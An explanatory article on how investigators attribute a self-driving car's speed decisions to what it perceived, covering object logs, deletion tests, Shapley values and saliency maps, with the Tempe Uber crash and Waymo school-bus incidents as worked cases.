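# Explaining self-driving car decisions by what the car perceived

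## How a self-driving car turns a scene into a speed

A self-driving car picks a path and a speed several times a second, using what its sensors register and a few other inputs, such as its route and its own current motion. Explaining one of those choices means working out which inputs led to it. Engineers want such explanations to help them repair faults, while regulators, insurers and accident investigators want them to settle who or what was responsible. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, includes an example from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Investigators have to look for clues in what the car observed and which road rules it acted on.

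The same problem comes up without a crash. A car may close on a cyclist from behind and accelerate when it could have held its speed or slowed. In July 2026, for example, a Tesla under test in the Brussels region repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. How well anyone can explain why a car accelerated depends a good deal on how its software works. In some designs the cyclist appears as an entry in a list that an engineer can read, but others have no such list.

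### One cyclist, from sensor to throttle

The easiest design to explain is the modular system, in which separate parts do separate jobs and each passes readable outputs to the next. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into perception, then prediction and planning, then control. Suppose the car, which engineers call the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users, is travelling at 30 km/h, and a cyclist 25 metres ahead is riding at 15 km/h near the right-hand kerb. All the numbers in this example are invented.

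The cyclist first appears as a patch of pixels in a camera image and, if the car has lidar, as a cluster of points where laser pulses bounced back. A detector turns this into a box with a position, a size and a heading. A classifier assigns possible labels to the box with a confidence for each, say 0.91 for "cyclist" and 0.06 for "pedestrian". The label matters later because a system that labels the box a signpost has no basis for predicting that it will move. A tracker then matches the box with boxes from earlier moments and uses the change in position to calculate the object's speed, here 15 km/h.

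The predictor might then give a probability of 0.85 to the cyclist continuing along the kerb and 0.15 to the cyclist swinging left around a parked van. The planner uses these predictions to choose what the car does over the next few seconds. Kuznietsov and colleagues split planning further into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour (such as following or overtaking the cyclist) and finding a collision-free, comfortable and physically possible path for that behaviour.

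The planner outputs a trajectory, a sequence of future positions with times attached, which also determines the car's speed. Suppose the plan puts the car 4.2, 8.6 and 13.3 metres ahead of its current position after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. The car then covers 4.2 metres in the first half-second, 4.4 in the next and 4.7 in the last. Dividing each distance by half a second gives speeds of 8.4, 8.8 and 9.4 metres per second, and dividing the changes in speed by half a second gives accelerations of 0.8 and 1.2 metres per second squared. The controller only has to adjust the throttle to follow the plan. So "why did it accelerate?" is nearly always a question about the trajectory, unless the controller failed to follow it.

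Each module in this chain can log what it passes to the next, which makes errors easier to trace in a modular system, as Kuznietsov and colleagues note. If the log shows a signpost where there was a cyclist, the error is in perception and there is no need to inspect the planner. But if the log shows a cyclist, that only establishes that the planner had the information, not whether it affected the speed. And even when every part of a system is readable, the whole can be too large for anyone to follow from input to output.

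### What disappears in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory, which a separate controller often follows. Any information about the cyclist is in thousands of unlabeled numbers inside the network, so there is no bounding box to inspect and no predicted path to compare with what the cyclist did.

Tesla accepted this loss because it found human values very hard to write down as code, according to its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. He has said that the company used to prefer a modular approach because it was so much easier to debug. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him on this, and also quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who argues that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. During training, the error in the final trajectory sends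 corrections back through the whole network, which can be one block or several parts with readable outputs between them.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system that drives its cars. An encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a set of objects, a second component interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectory. Engineers can look at the object list to see whether it includes a cyclist. But the encoder also passes on what Waymo calls embeddings, strings of numbers whose meaning the network determines during training. Deleting the cyclist from the list may well leave traces of it in the embeddings, so the list is probably not a complete account of the information available to the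 decoder.

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a language model, and it can produce text as well as a trajectory. EMMA, a Waymo research prototype based on Google's Gemini, is one example. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* includes a diagram of EMMA in which the model receives camera images, a route command such as "turn left", and a text description of the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. The language model brings general knowledge that driving data alone may not supply. It also lets people ask the car for a reason and get a sentence back, perhaps that the cyclist is keeping right and there is room to pass.

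That sentence is another output of the network, and nothing in the design guarantees that it describes how the network produced the trajectory. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system explainable if it delivers something in the form of an explanation along with its decision, and traceable if an outside auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. A vision-language-action model can easily be explainable without being traceable.

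All of these designs were on public roads in some form in 2026. Waymo's hybrid had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). Tesla's end-to-end system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires the driver to keep watching the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, says that a car with this system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. That distinction matters a lot for liability but less here, because software still chooses the speed.

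The Chinese carmaker XPENG sells what it calls a vision-language-action system. It launched the second generation in March 2026, according to XPENG's *AI Transforms the World* (2026), and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports a full rollout on 22 September. This system too counts as driver assistance for now, according to the road test in MotorBox's *Ho provato Xpeng P7 con VLA 2.0 in Cina*. The version XPENG presented in August keeps 30 seconds of past driving in memory, predicts the movements of other road users 6 seconds ahead, generates several trajectories and selects one, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). With that much memory, the car could accelerate because of something it passed 20 seconds earlier.

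Older thinking has not died out either. The Belgian company Aidoptation won a permit to test a car on motorways at 120 km/h with "deterministic models, not AI", according to Popa (2026), in *EU's first Level 4 self-driving highway test*. (Level 4 means that the car needs no human driver within set conditions.)

### Attribution, baseline and signed effect

Whatever the design, most explanation methods produce a number called an attribution, which measures how much one part of the input contributed to a given output of a model. The part could be an object in a list or a region of an image, and the output could be the planned acceleration one second ahead.

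A contribution only makes sense against something, and that something is the baseline. The natural baseline for the cyclist is the same scene with the cyclist gone. Write *a*(scene) for the acceleration that the planner chooses in a given scene. Then

effect of the cyclist = *a*(scene with the cyclist) − *a*(scene without the cyclist).

Suppose the planner chooses an acceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared with the cyclist there and 1.4 on the empty road. The cyclist's effect is −0.6. The car accelerated past the cyclist, but less than it would have on the empty road, so we have to look elsewhere in the scene for what made it speed up. A method that drops the minus sign would report a large contribution of 0.6, and a reader might well conclude that the car sped up because of the cyclist. A signed effect avoids that mistake by keeping the direction of the change in planned speed or acceleration.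 The survey by Omeiza and colleagues allows for signed effects, because its "input influence" measure can be positive or negative.

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the effect. If the investigator replaces the cyclist with a parked van, and the planner then chooses only 0.3, the effect of having a cyclist instead of a van is +0.5. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, so an attribution is hard to use if its baseline isn't reported.

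When several inputs act together, the score for one can depend on which others are already in the scene. Shapley values account for this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be added. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn against treating importance scores as causes, because one can often alter the scores without changing the model's output. The subtraction above is safer from this problem because it comes from running the planner twice, whereas many attribution methods never run the model on a changed scene.

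### Accelerating instead of what?

A baseline sets what the scene is compared with, but the decision needs a comparison too. Someone who asks "Why did it accelerate?" may have expected the car to hold its speed or to brake, and the answer can depend on which.

For example, a toy planner considers three options, gives each one a penalty on each of three criteria, and picks the option with the lowest total. These penalties are also invented.

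| Option | Falling short of the target speed | Closeness to the cyclist | Closeness to the car behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hold speed | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Brake | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The planner accelerates instead of holding its speed because of the target speed. Without that column, the totals are 5, 4 and 6, and holding speed wins. It accelerates instead of braking because of the car behind. If that column is removed, the totals become 5, 7 and 4, and the planner brakes. Someone who asked only "why did it accelerate?" could get either answer without learning that there was another. The cyclist counts against accelerating in both comparisons, and removing it doesn't change the choice.

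Omeiza and colleagues separate these questions in their survey. "Why did you do X?" calls for a factual explanation, "Why did you not do Y?" for a contrastive one, and "What would you do if Z?" for a counterfactual one. A counterfactual is a version of the scene with one thing changed to see whether the decision changes. In 2021 they found that contrastive and counterfactual explanations were rare in research on autonomous driving, yet an injured cyclist or an investigator would usually be asking the contrastive question.

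An end-to-end model has no table of penalties to read. If the model scores several candidate trajectories, an investigator can compare the score of the chosen one with the score of one that holds speed. If it produces a single trajectory, the investigator has to define the alternatives by hand, for example by counting any acceleration within 0.2 metres per second squared of zero as holding speed and any below −0.5 as braking. Those thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and they can affect whether a change in the scene counts as changing the decision.

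### Five rival causes

The list below gives possible reasons the car accelerated near the cyclist, as background for the methods that follow. It is meant to help the reader and is not a standard taxonomy.

1. *The car missed the cyclist or misclassified it.* The detector produced no box, or produced one and labelled it as something that does not move. The planner then acted sensibly on a false picture of the road.

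2. *The car registered the cyclist and predicted that it would stay clear.* Perception worked. The predictor gave most of the probability to a path along the kerb, and the planner saw no conflict with going faster. The prediction may have been reasonable even if the cyclist then swung out.

3. *The car registered the cyclist and sped up in order to pass.* Here the cyclist really is the reason for the acceleration. On an empty road the car would have carried on at 30 km/h, and it went faster to get the overtaking over with.

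4. *Something else in the scene set the speed.* The car may have misread a speed limit, or a gap may have opened in the traffic ahead. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), on the Belgian tests, describes a Tesla that often recognised a 30 km/h limit correctly and then displayed 50. Surrounding traffic can have the same effect without any misreading. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on the exemptions that the company requested for its system, includes permission to match the traffic in certain cases even above the detected limit.

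5. *The cause was not in the scene at all.* EMMA takes in a route command and the car's own past motion, and Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reports Elluswamy as saying that Tesla's network processes navigation maps and motion data along with the camera images. A car that was already accelerating may simply continue, particularly if the network has learned the shortcut of copying its own recent speed.

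More than one of these can be true at once. A car that detects a speed limit of 50 can speed up more to overtake the cyclist, but it is unlikely to try unless it also predicts that the cyclist will stay close to the kerb.

A single test also reveals more about some of these cases than others. If an investigator removes the cyclist from the scene and the planned acceleration drops, the cyclist had been raising it, which suggests that the car was planning to overtake. If the acceleration barely changes, the network might not have detected the cyclist, the predictor might have placed it safely out of the way, or a speed sign or the car's recorded speed might have outweighed its effect. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator needs other evidence, such as whether the network registered a cyclist, and what the planner does when the cyclist stays in place and the sign or the recorded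 speed changes.

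## Tracing a decision through the car's list of detected objects

When a car has a modular system, an investigator can start with the log of its detected objects. The investigator can rule out some of the five rival causes from the log alone, but usually has to change the list of objects and rerun the planner to find out which of the others set the speed.

### What the log contains

The perception module keeps an entry for every object and updates it several times a second. The cyclist's entry contains a class, current position and speed, and might also contain positions from the past two seconds. The prediction module then adds the cyclist's predicted paths.

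Engineers call the past positions the track history, and the predictor uses it to work out how an object is moving. If the cyclist was 1.0 metre from the kerb half a second ago and is 1.4 metres from it now, the cyclist is moving into the road at 0.8 metres per second. Without the earlier position, the predictor has to get the direction from something else, such as the way cyclists usually move.

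Investigators can replay a log in two ways. They can play it back and read what each module passed to the next, which covers only what happened. Or they can feed the recorded data into the driving software and let it plan again, perhaps with an object removed or with a newer version of the software. This can show what would have happened, provided that the software first reproduces the original plan from the original data. If it doesn't, there is little point in interpreting how the plan changes when an object is removed.

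### Tempe, second by second

The most detailed public example is probably the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with a human operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Uber for a playback of the sensor data and built a timeline from it. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

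| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Class given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | not yet detected | – |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | not yet detected | – |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
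| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

Uber's system predicted an object's path from its track history and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object of class "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains that the system stopped using the history whenever the class changed. Each change therefore left the predictor with a single position and no direction of travel. The woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane, but the system no longer used the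 earlier positions that would have shown this.

The lost history was probably only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept the same classification long enough to use a little history, but it still predicted movement along the left lane because that was the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle. Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped. The system assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could project a path from the person's observed velocity for as long as it kept that classification. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that didn't account for jaywalking.

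By 1.2 seconds before impact, the list contained an object directly in the car's way. The car didn't brake hard then because Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. If, after that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the braking limits Uber had set, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

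The log also shows that the car had accelerated because the speed limit had risen. It began to speed up 9.9 seconds before impact and reached 44.1 mph (71 km/h) 4.1 seconds later, an acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared. Radar first detected the woman 0.2 seconds after that, so she can't have affected the acceleration. The car slowed slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because its planned route included a right turn, not in reaction to her. Someone with only the speeds and the video could easily have misread both changes in speed.

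All of this comes from data that Uber supplied. The NTSB checked the car's recorded motion against separate logs from Volvo's own control modules, and the two matched. The NTSB had no second source for the classes and predicted paths.

Uber also simulated the scene with software from September 2018. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the crash. But by the time Uber resumed testing that December, it had made several changes, including keeping the track history when an object's class changed and allowing the system to predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. A simulation that includes several changes can't show how much harm the lost history did by itself. To measure that, Uber would have had to rerun the old software with the track history kept and nothing else changed.

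The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The log explains the car's planned speed, but that is not enough to determine responsibility for the crash.

### A school bus in Austin

The object list would have been much less useful for explaining what a Waymo car did in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how the car, with nobody in it, approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"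 The worker answered "No", and the car set off again and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The wrong information came from the car's own perception and prediction in Tempe, but from a person in Austin. An investigator who looked only at the detected objects in Austin would see the car stop for a bus and then drive past it, and might look for a detection that had briefly dropped out. The explanation is in the message log, so a useful replay has to include messages as well as objects, with matching timestamps. The sequence doesn't show why the worker answered "No", and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

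Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin before, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes inferred that the car was blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo says it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, so the January car was already running the corrected software.

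The two failures look the same to a bystander, but in one the car makes a bad prediction about the bus, and in the other a human gives the car a bad answer. Fixing the first does nothing about the second. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. In its filing, NHTSA dated "a majority" of the incidents it had identified to after the fix, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A query isn't a finding, and the later incidents may not share a cause.

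### Deleting an object and planning again

In Tempe, the order of events was enough to rule the woman out as a cause of the acceleration. Usually, though, the road user in question is already on the list when the car speeds up. If it is a cyclist, the obvious test is to delete the cyclist from the list and run the planner again. The difference between the two plans is the cyclist's signed effect. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method by Refaat and colleagues that used this difference to decide which road users should get most of the car's computing time.

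The investigator has to remove the cyclist from the earlier moments as well as the latest one. Otherwise, the planner gets data showing a cyclist who has just vanished, which isn't the same as a road where the cyclist was never present. The investigator also has to recalculate the predictions for everyone else, since the car may have predicted that a van would swing out around the cyclist. Removing the cyclist from camera images is harder still, because something has to fill the gap.

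Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h and three things could affect its plan: a speed limit that it has read as 50 (S), a cyclist ahead (C), and a free oncoming lane (G). Without S, the car keeps to a limit of 30. To remove G, the investigator has to add a vehicle to the oncoming lane, because deleting objects can't test the effect of a gap. The investigator runs the planner on all eight combinations and gets these invented results.

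| Present | Planned acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| S | 0.8 |
| C | −1.0 |
| G | 0 |
| S and C | −0.6 |
| S and G | 0.8 |
| C and G | 0.4 |
| S, C and G | 1.2 |

The real scene had a cyclist, a speed limit and a free lane, and the car accelerated at 1.2. Without the cyclist it would have accelerated at 0.8, so the cyclist raised the acceleration by 0.4. The car was speeding up to overtake. By the same test, the speed limit raised the acceleration by 0.8 and the free lane raised it by 1.8.

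These three effects add up to 3.0, although the car accelerated at only 1.2. The sum is too high because the cyclist and the free lane produce the overtaking together, but each deletion test counts the full effect as due to the one input removed.

### Sharing out the acceleration with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the double counting. Starting from nothing, each input gets the average of what it adds to the acceleration over every order of arrival:

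φ(*i*) = Σ [ *t*! (*n* − *t* − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *a*(*T* and *i*) − *a*(*T*) ]

Here φ(*i*) is the Shapley value of input *i*, and *a* is the planned acceleration. The sum runs over every set *T* of the other inputs, including the empty one, *t* is the number of inputs in *T*, and *n* is the number of inputs altogether. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *T* come before *i*. With three inputs it is 1/3 when *T* is empty, 1/6 when *T* contains one input, and 1/3 when it contains two. For the cyclist this gives

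φ(C) = 1/3 × (−1.0) + 1/6 × (−1.4) + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.37.

The six orders make it easier to see where the minus sign comes from.

| Order of arrival | S adds | C adds | G adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, G | 0.8 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| S, G, C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, S, G | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| C, G, S | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| G, S, C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| G, C, S | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average | 0.73 | −0.37 | 0.83 |

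Every row adds up to 1.2, and so do the averages, apart from rounding. *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers* (2022), which uses Shapley values to score the cues behind human drivers' decisions to merge, lists this property as local accuracy. It is a large part of the method's appeal because no part of the total is left out or counted twice.

The deletion test gave the cyclist +0.4, but the cyclist's Shapley value is −0.37. In the three orders where the free lane is added before the cyclist, the cyclist contributes +0.4 because the car can overtake. In the other three, the cyclist is added while the oncoming lane is still full, so the car slows down behind the cyclist. The Shapley value averages over all six orders, but the lane was free on the actual road, so half of those orders involve scenes that the car wasn't in.

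The deletion figure shows that this cyclist, on this road, made the car go faster by 0.4. The Shapley value divides the 1.2 among the three inputs, counting from a road with none of them. The cyclist's share of that total is −0.37, not +0.4, but the negative share is not evidence that the cyclist held the car back.

The investigator can also treat the free lane as part of the background and divide the acceleration between the other two. The baseline is then G alone, with an acceleration of 0. The cyclist adds 0.4 and the speed limit adds 0.8, whichever comes first, so these are their Shapley values. They still add up to 1.2, but the cyclist's value has changed sign only because the baseline is different.

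Neither number directly explains why the car accelerated instead of holding its speed or slowing. If holding speed again means any acceleration within 0.2 of zero, deleting only the cyclist leaves 0.8 and deleting only the limit leaves 0.4, so the car accelerates in both cases. It holds its speed only when both are deleted. With the lane free, either one was enough to make the car accelerate, so a test that deletes one thing at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Roelofs and colleagues describe the same problem with two pedestrians who block a car's path. Removing either one still leaves the car blocked, so neither seems to matter. The free lane is why the car didn't slow. With traffic in that lane, the planner chooses −0.6.

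*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026), which works on regions of camera images, gives separate scores for keeping an input and for removing it. A region is sufficient if the plan stays much the same when the planner gets only that region, and necessary if the plan changes a lot without it. In the invented example, the speed limit comes closest to being sufficient, since it produces 0.8 of the 1.2 by itself. The free lane is the most necessary, since removing it changes the plan by 1.8, though it has no effect by itself.

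An input's score also depends on what the planner does without it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates this with a car that turns right at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. One version of the car follows the direction if it can read it. Another turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance. Both choose at random if they can't read what they need, and both turn right when the whole sign is visible. By the formula above, the direction gets all of the credit in the first version because it raises the probability of a right turn by 0.5, while in the second the direction and the distance get 0.25 each. In the cyclist example, "no limit of 50" meant that the car fell back on 30. If it fell back on the speed of the surrounding traffic, S would get a different score.

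The number of planner runs doubles with each added input. Three inputs take eight runs, but thirty take more than a billion, so in practice people try a random sample of orders or group the objects. Deleting objects one at a time takes only one extra run per object.

### When irrelevant road users change the forecast

A deletion test measures what the planner responds to, which might not be sensible. In 2022 Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo studied how often forecasting models respond to road users who shouldn't matter. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded drives. The models forecast the recording car's own path, which is close to what a planner does, but they didn't control the car.

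Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user that affected the car's driving at any point. The researchers told them to include doubtful cases, and counted a road user as "causal" if any of the five marked it, because they wanted to be confident that the rest were irrelevant. On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians. Roelofs and colleagues suggest this is because cyclists share the road with the car and don't keep to the road's boundaries the way cars do, whereas many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

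The dataset stores each road user's position, velocity and heading ten times a second, with a flag that marks whether the measurement is valid. To delete a road user, the researchers set that flag to false for the whole scene, and they checked that each model then did not use the rest of that road user's data. They deleted all the non-causal road users and compared the forecasts before and after.

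Each model produced six possible paths, and the error was the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest of the six. After the deletion, this error changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, depending on the model, or 25 to 38% of its original size. The researchers counted both increases and decreases as changes, because the forecast improved in many scenes (43% of them for the model called MultiPath++). The average error of MultiPath++ rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, about 5%. In most scenes the error barely changed, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres.

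The number of deleted road users also matters. Across the models, deleting all the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, and deleting all the non-causal ones changed it by 0.131 metres. But a typical scene has far more non-causal road users. When the researchers deleted only as many of them as there were causal ones, the change fell to 0.051 metres. So the models did respond more to the road users that people thought relevant, but they also responded to the others, which is a reason to worry about the planner's reliability.

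Roelofs and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or may have been trained on few nearly empty roads. They may also have inferred the road's position from other vehicles instead of the map, since some forecasts didn't follow the road layout once those vehicles were removed. Training on scenes with some parked vehicles missing helped a bit, reducing the average change for one model from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

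For the cyclist, a deletion effect of 0.4 could therefore be real but unrelated to overtaking. The planner might behave oddly when the road is emptier. A simple check is to delete something irrelevant as well, such as a parked car 60 metres behind, and see how much the plan changes. If that also changes the acceleration by 0.4, the cyclist's score doesn't mean much. The 2022 results don't show how often this would happen with speed, because their error measure combines going the wrong way with going at the wrong speed.

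### What came after

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the labels for missing indirect influence. A vehicle three places ahead in a queue can make the car brake through its effect on the vehicles in between, but Roelofs and colleagues had told their labellers not to follow such chains. Another objection is that the labellers judged road users one at a time, while the test deletes them all together. Ten vehicles that are each irrelevant may matter as a group, so a model that responds to their removal may be reacting correctly. Both objections suggest that some of the 0.131 metres was a reasonable response, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

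Other researchers have still reused the labels. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) uses them with MultiPath++ to separate useful road users from misleading ones, and *Curb Your Attention* (2024) uses the same deletion to test a forecaster that limits the attention it gives to road users without a causal influence. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) applies the idea to world models, networks that generate simulated traffic for training and testing, and scores them on how realistically they simulate the road users that affect the car.

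*Learning to Explain While Planning* (September 2026) describes a planner that produces its attribution while it drives, without needing to delete anything. It takes in the histories of other road users, the map and the route, and outputs six scores alongside each trajectory. The scores estimate how strongly six rules influenced the plan, among them collision avoidance, the speed limit and progress towards the destination. The scores come from an extra part of the network, which the researchers trained to imitate values they had calculated from the planner's gradients. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to small changes.

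This suits questions like the one about the toy planner's penalties, where the answer was a rule and not an object. If the speed-limit score is high as the car accelerates past the cyclist, an engineer has good reason to check which limit the car had read. But the scores are never negative, so they alone don't show whether a rule pushed the speed up or down. And a high score for collision avoidance could come from the cyclist or from an oncoming van, so the engineer would still have to delete each one in turn and rerun the planner.

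## Heat maps that tie a planned speed to parts of the camera image

An end-to-end model has no object list to edit, so an investigator who wants to know how the cyclist affected its speed has to work from the pixels. The usual tool is a heat map (or saliency map), which marks the parts of the camera image with high attribution. Most methods for making one come from image classification, where a network gives each label a score and the map explains one score. A planner outputs a trajectory instead, so the investigator first has to decide which number the map should explain.

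### Reducing a trajectory to one number

Suppose the invented trajectory from earlier continues for another half-second, in which the car covers 4.9 metres. Its planned speed two seconds from now, *v*, is 9.8 metres per second. The car is now travelling at 8.3 metres per second, so the planned increase is 1.5 metres per second.

A map of *v* leaves out steering, which is an advantage. In a map that explains the whole trajectory at once, a cyclist who made the car speed up can look the same as one who made it move left.

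Some models score several candidate trajectories and use the best one. A small change to the image may barely affect *v*, or may make it jump because a different candidate now scores highest. For these models, mapping the difference in score between the chosen trajectory and one that keeps the speed constant is probably better.

### From gradients to random masks

The simplest heat map is the gradient of *v* with respect to each pixel:

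*E*(*x*) = ∂*v*/∂*x*

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines this and the next two methods for class scores, but *v* can take the place of the class score. A positive value means that making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the planned speed. This differs from the cyclist's signed effect because the pixel signs depend partly on what the cyclist is wearing. Brightening a dark jacket might make the cyclist harder to distinguish from a pale road, and brightening a white jacket might do the opposite.

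Gradients also miss effects that have levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Suppose the network reduces the cyclist's pixels to a detection strength *e*, which is 0 with no cyclist and 2 in this image, and plans a speed of 10.6 − 0.8 × min(*e*, 1). The cyclist lowers the speed from 10.6 to 9.8. But at *e* = 2, making the cyclist slightly clearer or fainter doesn't change the speed, so the gradient is zero and the cyclist doesn't appear on the map.

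Integrated gradients get around it by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image *x̄* to the real one:

*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x̄*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*v*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x* dα

In the example, the gradient is −0.8 for the first half of the path and zero for the second, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in *e*, which is 2, gives −0.8, the right answer. Over a whole image, the values add up to the planned speed for the real image minus the planned speed for the baseline. The method is related to Shapley values, but it changes all the pixels together in tiny steps.

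The weak point is the baseline, which is typically a black image. It's odd to compare the planned speed with the speed the car would plan if its cameras were blacked out. Black pixels also get a value of zero because *x* − *x̄* is zero, so the cyclist's black tyres can't appear on the map however much they affect the planned speed.

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps *A*ᵏ from the last of these layers, gives each one a weight equal to its average gradient, and adds them up:

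*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*v*/∂*A*ᵏ (summed over the *Z* cells of the grid)

map = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏ)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This makes sense in classification, where the user wants to see the evidence for a label, but in a map of planned speed it removes everything that slows the car down. If the cyclist lowers *v*, the cyclist disappears from the map, and someone could easily conclude that the network ignored them. The investigator can leave out the ReLU and use two colours for positive and negative values, or make a second map for −*v*.

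Attention weights are different because some networks calculate them anyway, as part of producing their output. The network gives each location *i* in the image a relevance score *f*ᵢ and turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

It then multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight before passing them on. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so they can't show whether a location raised or lowered the speed. To find out which, the investigator has to combine them with a gradient or a masking test. The map they produce is also the same for speed and steering.

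Random masking needs no access to the inside of the network at all. The investigator hides random sets of regions, runs the planner on each edited image, and compares averages:

score(*i*) = average *v* with region *i* visible − average *v* with region *i* hidden

This keeps the sign, but the score depends on what else is hidden. In the earlier example with the speed limit, the cyclist and the free lane, the eight planner runs can serve as eight masks, with acceleration in place of *v*. The average acceleration is 0 with the cyclist and 0.4 without, so the cyclist scores −0.4. This is close to the Shapley value of −0.37 and shares its drawback of counting scenes that the car wasn't in.

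### Steering maps in 2017

The early heat maps for driving networks explained steering. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to make them for PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA had trained to copy human drivers. PilotNet took in a front-camera image and output a steering command.

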